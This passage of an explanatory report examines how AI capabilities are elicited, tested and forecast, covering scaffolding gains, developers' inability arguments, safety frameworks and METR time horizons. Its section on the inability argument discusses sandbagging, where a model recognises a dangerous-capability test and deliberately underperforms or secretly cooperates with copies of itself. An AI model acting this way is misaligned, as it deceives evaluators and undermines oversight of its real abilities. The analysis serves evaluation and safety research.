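| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |

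The compute to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000, and some of the techniques needed only 0.01%, or $5,000. Very few organisations could have trained GPT-4, but thousands could have paid to improve it if they had had the weights.

Individual estimates are unreliable. Two compare models from different families, and some of the larger models had poorly planned training, which makes the gain from a technique look bigger. A huge gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that benchmark. One combination of techniques was estimated to match a 1.2-million-fold increase in training compute on a set of mathematics problems, which Davidson and colleagues themselves find implausible. The measure is meaningless for many agent tasks, because a model without a scaffold can't do them at any size.

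A gain also applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. A model that has learned to use a calculator is better at arithmetic but not at chemistry. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* omitted this qualification when it summarised findings by Davidson and colleagues, describing the techniques as improving systems' capabilities about as much as five times more pretraining resources would. Davidson and colleagues had found that most techniques improved performance on particular benchmarks by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, but had warned that this didn't make the techniques as useful overall as five times the compute.

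### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The largest single gain researchers have since measured this way came from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. In August 2025, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match o1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, such a model would have needed about nine times as much as GPT-4o. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about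 10. Reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

Part of this gain comes from the longer answers. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain in two Claude models to the training and half to the extra thinking. Epoch AI also had to guess which older model each newer one was built on. About one benchmark in ten showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were greatest in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Still, anyone who projected GPT-4o's future at its release in May 2024 by extrapolating past gains from better prompts and tools would have had no data on the technique that mattered most.

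Attackers can improve an agent on a much smaller budget than a developer's. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised a hacking agent's score on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles by more than 40% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to over 70%), using the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end chip. They argue that evaluators should estimate what an adversary could achieve by repeatedly improving the agent within a fixed budget.

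Combining techniques can also add more than the sum of their separate gains. *Humains-Junior* (2025) tested a small language model on 500 factual questions, with and without extra fine-tuning and with and without a reasoning scaffold. Alone, the fine-tuning added nothing to the model's original score of 55.0%, and the scaffold added 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Together they added 17.7 points. Davidson and colleagues expected each further technique to add less, but they had few studies that tested combinations. One experiment on a small model doesn't settle which pattern is more common, but it shows that an evaluator who tests techniques separately and adds up the gains can greatly underestimate their combined effect.

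A model whose weights never change may keep improving as better models appear and write scaffolds for it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), various models wrote scaffolds for a fixed weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own, its accuracy rose by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scaffolds by stronger models raised it considerably further.

Other recent evidence suggests that elaborate scaffolds add little to models that already have good basic tools. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) used a benchmark of machine-learning competitions that ranks agents against human entrants. They varied only the software, keeping the model, hardware and time limit the same. The biggest improvement by far came from letting the model read files, run code and fix its own errors, instead of having it send a complete program and see the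 error message only if the program crashed. Once the model had these tools, the choice of search strategy hardly mattered. The largest difference between two strategies was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6. Teams of agents didn't help either. On a subset of 14 tasks, a single agent won medals 56% of the time, compared with 33% for three agents that could send each other messages.

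Brilliantov and colleagues then compared their simple agent with four elaborate public scaffolds, and none beat it with any of the strongest models. One of the four had a higher average with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, although the intervals overlapped. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that developers now train models to do much of what scaffolds used to do. They also cite Sghaier and colleagues, who found no significant improvement across 35 releases of software-engineering scaffolds when the model stayed the same.

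This fits METR's 2024 result, where the developer's training added far more than the testers' scaffolding. It fits less well with Starace's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 gained 28 points on hard office tasks from a different scaffold, though different tools may explain some of that gain. A basic set of tools seems essential. Further scaffolding seems to usually add little to a strong model on tasks like those its developer trained it for, while its effect on unusual tasks seems less predictable. Most dangerous tasks are probably unusual in this sense, since developers have no reason to train models on them. The results also provide little evidence about new training methods, which have produced the largest gains.

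### The inability argument

Developers often argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous capability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call this an inability argument, as opposed to an argument that safeguards will prevent harm or that the model won't attempt it. In full, the version that covers the months after release has four premises:

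1. The test tasks stand for the threat.
2. The testers drew out the model's abilities at least as well as an adversary could.
3. The model did not underperform on purpose.
4. Any improvement before the next test will stay within the safety margin.

If all four hold, a model that failed the tests is safe to deploy until the next ones.

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that test tasks can represent the threat, because an attacker can choose a route that the testers never thought of. They add that a model trained on genetic data as well as text, for example, might notice biological dangers that no human expert would think to test. The usual reply is to test steps that every route must include, and to make the test versions easier than the real ones. A model that can't do the easy version of a necessary step presumably can't carry out the whole attack. This reply is good when physics or chemistry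 makes a step unavoidable, but it is weaker in hacking, where there is usually another way in, and it can't cover a threat the testers haven't listed.

The second premise compares the testers with an adversary, so its strength depends on who the adversary is. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a hypothetical test team of 100 full-time contractors. Such a team would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try the same thing, and its members would be more skilled. They could also use a helpful-only model and fine-tune it, which ordinary customers can't do. But an intelligence service could outmatch the testers, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can't estimate how good such an opponent is, because the information is secret.

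The third premise concerns sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test of a dangerous ability and deliberately does badly. Redwood Research thinks training a model to be helpful on all requests would remove a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, since it would also appear during that training. This training might not remove sandbagging confined to a few strategically important tests. Developers can respond by training the model on the dangerous task itself and rewarding success. If the model holds back there too, the training should push it to stop.

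That reply has gaps. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If a model sandbags on only one task, such as secretly cooperating with other copies of itself, that task may not be in the training set. Training on human demonstrations also fails if the model is capable of better strategies than the demonstrators. When Redwood Research wrote the analysis, it did not think models could sandbag so selectively, which would have made the third premise safe without any special training. That judgement has to be reassessed for each new model.

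Only the fourth premise is about the future, and the history of reasoning training is a strong reason to doubt it. Nobody can reliably predict what researchers will discover in the next six months. Defenders of the premise can answer that it has to hold only for a short period and a stated group of users, and that a developer who keeps control of the model can test it again. The strength of that answer depends on whether the developer does keep control and on the size of the margin.

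### What company reports have ruled out

Published reports have often stated this argument's conclusion without its premises. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, it wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully with known biological threats. It published results from four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored near the maximum on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why those results fell short of its threshold, or what result would have crossed it. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently or completely help users through the main bottlenecks. It published scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

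Both conclusions may have been correct. Answering questions about a laboratory procedure is easier than guiding a beginner through one, so a model could do well on the tests and still give little practical help. But this argument depends on how much harder the real task is than the tests, and neither company published a measurement of that.

Reports also give reason to doubt the second premise. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.21 from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 from its successor. METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older model, so the gap between the two testers' scores for that model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task, and later recalculated the score as about 0.72 with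 several attempts. Anyone who used the lower figures to rule out a capability was relying on weak elicitation.

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies mostly don't test versions of a model specially trained for one dangerous task. OpenAI was the only company that had committed to this testing, and he found limited evidence that it was doing it. The lack of testing matters most if someone steals the model's weights.

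### Fixed and changing deployments

The inability argument is easiest to defend when the model, product, tools and users all stay the same, which Redwood Research calls a stationary deployment. Testers can then compare themselves directly with the adversaries they stand in for. Once methods start to improve, the test team has to stand in for everyone who may work on the model in future, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer can produce a substitute for "the entirety of the ML research community".

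A developer who keeps the weights on its own servers can treat a changing deployment as a series of short fixed ones. It tests the model with the best current methods, tests again when methods have improved (a later section covers the timing), and monitors customers' use between tests. If a new scaffold makes the model dangerous, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. Stelling and colleagues make the same point about policies, arguing that better scaffolds may call for new safeguards even though the model is the same. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer who monitors use this way may need a smaller margin.

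Publishing the weights removes these options. The developer can still run new tests, but it can't act on a bad result, because copies are already on other people's computers. Attackers can also fine-tune the model, which takes away the testers' main advantage. For a model with published weights, the fourth premise therefore has to cover every improvement anyone will make while the model is worth using, including scaffolds written by future models. Someone who steals the weights gains most of the same freedom, so a claim about a model on a company's servers depends partly on the company's security.

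Suppose a developer tests a model in January, finds nothing dangerous, and publishes the weights in February. In August, a public fine-tuning method gives the model a dangerous ability. The January result was correct, and so was a claim limited to January's methods. But a claim that the published model was safe would have been wrong from the day of its release.

### A safety margin in numbers

A safety margin allows for imperfect elicitation and later improvement by setting the alarm below the danger level. Davidson and colleagues describe two simple ways to do this, lowering either the success rate at which a task counts as passed or the number of tasks a model must pass. Anthropic's original 2023 policy did both. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the alarm went off when the model passed half the tasks. The 10% threshold covers a model that becomes more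 reliable at things it can already sometimes do, but it gives no warning about a task that the model never completes today and will complete with next year's tools.

An invented example shows how to calculate a margin. A developer decides that a model is dangerous if it can complete 60% of a set of tasks. From past experience, the developer thinks good attackers might get 5 points more out of a model than its own testers do. It also expects six months of new techniques to help as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, which has added about 10 points on these tasks. The margin is 5 + 10 = 15 points, so the developer sets its alarm at a score of 45%.

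A new model scores 42% and passes. The developer projects that it will reach 42 + 5 + 10 = 57% by the next test, just under the 60% danger level. But the developer estimated the 10-point gain from new techniques using older models. If those techniques help the new model as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would, they add 20 points instead, and the model reaches 67%. If the gains accumulate evenly, it crosses 60% after about four months, about two months before the next test.

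The margin can be too small even if the techniques improve the new model's odds of success by no more than they improved the old model's. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, on which the same improvement adds few points near the bottom and many in the middle. Suppose a new scaffold raised an old model's score from 5% to 10%, slightly more than doubling its odds of success from 1:19 to 1:9. The same proportional increase in odds would raise the new model's score from 42% to just over 60%. A developer who simply added the old gain of 5 points would expect 47%.

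Newer models seem to gain more from some techniques. Davidson and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning helped large models more than small ones, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly distinguishes training methods that work about equally well at every scale from those that mainly help models trained with a lot of compute. By contrast, the elaborate scaffolds that Brilliantov and colleagues tested may have helped only the weakest model. A plausible explanation is that a scaffold that tells the model what to do next helps a model that can't plan, while tools and thinking time help most if the model is good enough to use them well. A developer should therefore measure the gain from each kind of technique on its most recent models rather than assume one average gain for all techniques.

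The developer should also plan for larger gains than the average. Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training was a factor of 10, but its range reached 100. If the central estimate is a median, a margin based on it will be too small half the time. In the example, allowing for a factor of 100 means a margin of 25 points and an alarm at 35%, so the model that scored 42% would need stronger safeguards straight away. The developer may then pay for safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and it has to weigh that cost against the harm that a dangerous model could do before the next test.

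### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) treats any one-time effort to elicit a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that developers need safety tests to show what a model can't do, not to give a lower bound. The objection is fair. OpenAI's sentence accurately describes what a test provides, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI uses a lower bound to decide that a model is below a threshold.

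Anthropic tried to fill this gap in its former policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which set four requirements for treating a model as below a threshold. These correspond closely to the inability argument. The company had to map the threats, run tests that gave strong evidence of inability, show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful results, and forecast whether further training and elicitation would improve those results before the next full round of tests. It had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible techniques. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had reached the threshold.

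Anthropic described the policy's forecasts as informal estimates of how far elicitation techniques would improve and how the model would score on the same tasks in the next round of testing. It also left some margin in case someone stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, but noted that estimating such effects was "very difficult given the state of research today". Because it had no measure of progress in post-training, it went by elapsed time, and treated six months' worth of new methods as a reason to consider a full reassessment. A rough forecast is still useful, because readers learn what the developer expects and can check it against the next test.

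Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer includes the forecasting step in its main text. Each risk report must now describe the evidence on capabilities, assess the remaining risk and outline plans for monitoring and reducing it. These plans don't replace an estimate of how much the risk will grow. Anthropic still addresses modified models in its recommendations for the whole industry, which call for a strong argument from developers that well-resourced groups could not cause a catastrophe with stolen or altered weights. Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis when a significantly more capable or riskier model arrives. A new technique that makes an existing model more capable doesn't trigger one, so readers may have to wait up to six months for the next report.

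OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 but continued to classify models under the Preparedness Framework that summer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three models in the family as "High" in biology and cybersecurity. On AI self-improvement, its introduction states, "None of them reach our High threshold". A month later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. A lower bound on capability is enough to support the statement about Astra. The statement about self-improvement is a claim of inability, and to extend it beyond the day of the tests, OpenAI would need to estimate how much later scaffolds and training could add.

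## Time horizons: one model's level and the trend across models

Better scaffolds and training improve existing models, and developers also release new ones every few months. Anyone who wants to know how quickly capability grows across releases will probably look at a chart that METR first published in March 2025. It plots each model by release date and time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes about half the time. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a rising straight line.

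People read three quantities off this chart. The height of a point is one model's level. The slope of the line is how fast the best models improved over some past period. Extending the line gives a projection, which is correct only if growth continues at the same rate. Someone who writes that AI can now do week-long tasks, and that this length doubles every four months, is making claims about a level and past growth, but most readers will extrapolate from them.

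### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures a level. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, add some detail about the data. The steps are:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The version of the suite from January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
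2. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one, two and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.
3. METR picks a scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the suite. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program.
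4. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the task length, t: log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).
5. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α ÷ β).
6. METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the tasks and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the answers. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.

Suppose t is in minutes and the fit gives α = 4.8 and β = 0.6. The model then succeeds on about 99% of one-minute tasks, and each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.6. The curve crosses 50% where log₂(t) = 4.8 ÷ 0.6 = 8, at 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same model's 80% horizon, where the log-odds are 1.39, is 52 minutes.

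The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and models usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people. At the horizon length, a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A user would therefore gain little by rerunning a model on most of these tasks.

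### "At least 16 hours"

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. METR estimated the model's time horizon to be at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

With five tasks, one task changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, and running each task six times adds little information because the runs mostly agree. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, so the 55 hours at the top of the interval came from the assumed shape of the curve. Bootstrapping tends to produce high upper ends here because a resample can leave out the few long tasks that the model failed. The fitted curve then barely falls and crosses 50% far beyond the longest tasks. METR notes on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are "unreliable with our current task suite".

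The suite had been running short of hard tasks for some time. In January, METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was still 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimate of about 12, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6. METR can compare two models somewhat better than this suggests, because they attempt the same tasks and share many of the same errors, but it can't measure either model's time horizon exactly.

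The published time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a METR note about this estimate, one of the main researchers behind the measure wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on November 20. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon of the best models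 doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A work week is about 40 hours, well past the point where the old suite stopped being reliable. The new suite's longer tasks address that problem but rely more on estimates, which make up most of the suite's human times. If METR's staff estimate 40 hours for a task that would really take 25, the horizon is too high by the same proportion, and bootstrapping won't reveal the error.

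Both news reports also state that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the 2025 estimate was a doubling every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up to four months in 2024. Readers who rely on the news reports would conclude that the growth rate has hardly changed since the first chart, but METR's estimate of the doubling time has roughly halved.

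The update also tested judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its researchers, and the staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. On the design task, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and every model from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. The figures of 40 hours and 3.6 months therefore describe work that a program can check, and nobody has comparable figures for judgment.

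### Why growth is easier to measure than a level

Suppose METR's professionals are all twice as fast as typical engineers. Each task would then take a typical engineer twice as long as METR estimates, and every model's horizon should be twice as long. On a logarithmic scale, this moves every point up by the same distance and doesn't change the slope of the line. Nor does any other error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor.

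Errors in individual levels also affect the trend less when the models span a long period. METR gives the example of GPT-2, from 2019, whose horizon might have been half a second or three seconds. Over the roughly 81 months between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 5.4 months (15.1 doublings) if GPT-2's was half a second, or every 6.5 months (12.5 doublings) if it was three seconds. A sixfold change in GPT-2's level therefore changes the doubling time by about a fifth. METR's actual estimate is even less sensitive because METR fits a line through many models.

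Two neighbouring models are not enough to estimate a growth rate, because over a short period the result depends heavily on the error in each measurement. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the time horizon rose from about 4.8 to 12 hours, which implies a doubling every 1.9 months. But the doubling time would be about 18 months if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its uncertainty interval, and less than three weeks if it was at the top.

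ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats each human time as exactly known. The reanalysis allowed for the small number of attempts per task, for failed attempts, and for tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The levels moved much more:

- Uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%.
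- Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test with public data. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are relative to short ones, and recent models would have higher horizons than the chart shows. This kind of error doesn't cancel out because it grows with task length.

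An error in the length of the longest tasks affects the recent trend more than the long-run one. From one minute to ten hours there are about nine doublings, and a twofold error adds or removes only one. Going from two hours to 16 takes only three doublings, which at 3.6 months each is just under 11 months. If the longest tasks really take twice as long as METR believes, there were four doublings in that time and the doubling time is 2.7 months. If they take half as long, there were two doublings and the doubling time is 5.4 months. METR acknowledges the problem. The note cites a colleague's point that most of the longer tasks had no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025. The new suite doesn't resolve this, because its task times are also mostly estimated.

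The evidence that horizons have doubled at least as fast as about every seven months since 2019 is strong, while the evidence for a doubling time of 3.6 months is good but weaker. The difference matters a great deal for projections, since a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year and a 3.6-month one by 10. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, noted that METR's first hint of a speed-up had depended on six data points. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing budgets. By November 2026 METR had found no slowdown.

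### What equal steps on the chart mean

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption in October 2026. They replaced log₂(t) in METR's formula with a flexible rising curve, a spline, which takes its shape from the data:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

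α differs between models, while β and the curve f are the same for all. In a second version, each task also has its own hidden difficulty, and tasks from the same family resemble each other. Nguyen and Fithian fitted both versions to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks.

The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore required much less added ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

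Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curves by fitting them to some of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. Both versions beat the simpler curve on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and the new horizon estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's published intervals. All the curves are nearly the same for the strongest models.

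Nguyen and Fithian did not test the doubling time. They used release dates only for plotting, and they write that they don't challenge the exponential growth. One of their results suggests that METR's chart is a good measure of something broader than time. When they ignored how long tasks take humans and plotted each model's estimated ability α on a suitable scale, the points almost exactly matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996).

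They warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours. If the curve has another flat stretch between a week and a month, a small improvement in models could quadruple the horizon within weeks. If it has a steep stretch, the horizon could stall while models keep improving. In either case, someone who had projected the models' ability correctly would still get the horizon wrong.

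### The choice of curve for the future

The choice of a logistic curve to describe how success falls with task length seems to matter little for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared it with a different formula on a set of mathematical programming problems and got the same rough ranking and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark and says they depend on the people who set the human times and on the mix of tasks.

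The exponential line through the models matters far more because people use it to forecast. METR defends the exponential because it fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects an S-shaped trend, which would level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would give very different estimates of the ceiling.

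This is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but also to be careful with the exponential. If the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, a good exponential fit can't show whether a ceiling is coming. The data don't rule out faster growth either. According to the METR note, a system able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. But there is little evidence on when or how sharply that will happen. The note cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which changing one assumption about this speed-up can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

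### From test tasks to real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular company or its code. METR acknowledges this, and describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, though an experienced team member might need much less time. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. One reason to expect this, according to the METR note, is that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so tests with automatic grading tend to resemble the training and overestimate performance elsewhere.

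The level also depends heavily on the field. METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. In some fields the measure doesn't work, because the time a task takes people doesn't predict whether a model will fail it. Nguyen and Fithian list video understanding as one such field.

METR replies that horizons in other fields also seem to grow exponentially, from different starting points. If so, the level on software tasks is a poor guide to other work, but the growth rate might still apply.

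Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes both the level and the growth rate of METR's time horizons, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, METR-style horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026.

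The ratios are approximate because METR hadn't measured those models. Naam converted their scores on a general capability index into horizons, a method the next section examines. The growth data cover only four months at one company, enough time for slightly more than one doubling at a 3.6-month doubling time. But the conversion alone can't explain a 33-fold gap, and OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on real tasks from its own work.

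How much this matters for safety depends on the risk. Breaking into a computer is quite similar to METR's tasks, because an attacker can see whether the break-in worked and needs little knowledge of a particular workplace. Running a research programme is more like the work on which models fall short.

Time horizons are also harder to interpret for very long tasks, because people rarely spend months on a project without talking to anybody, and METR's suite has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a person. If a model someday has a three-year horizon, it might be able to replace someone who gets regular advice from a manager, or to do that person's whole job alone. According to the METR note, the present tasks can't show which.

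### Twelve months ahead

To extrapolate a horizon, take a starting level H, a number of months m and a doubling time d:

projected horizon = H × 2^(m ÷ d)

The table applies this formula to Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, twelve months after each result. It uses METR's interval for Mythos Preview. For GPT-6 Astra, it uses a 40-hour work week and an assumed error of a factor of two in each direction, which is typical of past measurements according to the METR note. Recent intervals have been wider, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

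| Starting level | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, low end: 8.5 hours | 28 hours | 86 hours |
| Mythos Preview, reported level: 16 hours | 52 hours | 160 hours |
| Mythos Preview, high end: 55 hours | 180 hours | 550 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, half the reported level: 20 hours | 66 hours | 200 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, reported level: 40 hours | 130 hours | 400 hours |
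| GPT-6 Astra, twice the reported level: 80 hours | 260 hours | 810 hours |

Starting from a time horizon of 16 hours, the projection ranges from about 52 to 160 hours depending on the doubling time alone. Including the uncertainty interval on the starting level widens the range to 28 to 550 hours. The newer result gives a range of 66 to 810 hours, or from under two work weeks to almost five months of work.

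These sensitivity ranges show how the projection changes with the inputs. They have no probability attached, and the 95% level of METR's interval does not apply to them. Seven months and 3.6 months both summarize past growth, and nobody has estimated the chance that future growth will fall between them. Growth could stop, or become faster than any rate in the table. The inputs also aren't independent. If METR has overestimated the length of its longest tasks, the latest level and the recent growth rate are both too high, and multiplying them compounds the error.

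The further ahead the projection goes, the more the doubling time matters. After one year, projections at the two rates differ by a factor of about 3, less than the factor of 6.5 between the ends of the Mythos Preview interval. After 20 months, they differ by the same factor as the ends of the interval. After two years, a 40-hour horizon would have grown to about 430 hours at the slower rate and 4,100 hours at the faster one, or roughly eleven weeks and two years of work. Better measurements of today's models would do little to narrow that gap.

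METR originally extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one work month (167 hours) in 2030. Starting from 40 hours, models would reach that level in about 7 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. Even the slower rate now implies a date around the start of 2028, because the models of 2025 and 2026 improved faster than the long-run trend.

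## Nowcasting: estimating the present from late and partial data

Projections like these start from a measured level of capability, and the measurement is often out of date by the time anyone uses it. Developers may have released newer models that nobody has tested in the same way, and they also have unreleased ones. Weather forecasters and economists also have to act on incomplete information about current conditions. Both call their solution nowcasting, though they mean different things by it.

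In meteorology, a nowcast extrapolates observed weather a few hours ahead. The World Meteorological Organization sets the limit at two hours, while others go up to six. For example, a program can use radar images of a storm to work out its speed and direction, then calculate when it will reach an airport. Over such a short period, this method can predict individual storms that the models used for next-day forecasts are too coarse to capture.

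Economists cannot directly observe how fast the economy is growing now. In the United States, the first official figure for gross domestic product (GDP) comes out about a month after the quarter ends. An economic nowcast estimates the current quarter's growth from data that arrive sooner. AI evaluators have a similar problem because they also lack a direct measurement of present capability.

### From monthly figures to an estimate of GDP

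Economists used to combine their own judgement with small models that linked one or a few monthly figures to GDP. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, worked out how to use far more data. Their method has five steps:

1. Gather early indicators. The model uses about 200 monthly series on the US economy, including employment, industrial production, prices and business surveys, which arrive in 35 releases each month.
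2. Keep the gaps. A survey published in March describes March, but the industrial production figure published in March describes February. A table of the data therefore has a "jagged edge", with some columns longer than others. Cutting every column to the length of the shortest would throw away the newest data.
3. Summarise the series. Most of them rise and fall together, so two common factors, f₁ and f₂, can stand in for all 200. Each series is a constant, plus its own multiple of each factor, plus a remainder peculiar to that series. A statistical procedure called the Kalman smoother estimates the current factors from whatever data exist and gives missing entries no weight.
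4. Link the factors to GDP. The economists use past quarters to estimate the coefficients in a "bridge equation": GDP growth = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂.
5. Repeat the calculation after every release.

A data release changes the nowcast only if it differs from what the model predicted. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, call this difference "news" and multiply it by a weight for each series. Suppose the model expected retail sales to grow by 0.4%, they grew by 0.1%, and the weight is 0.5. The nowcast then falls by 0.15 percentage points.

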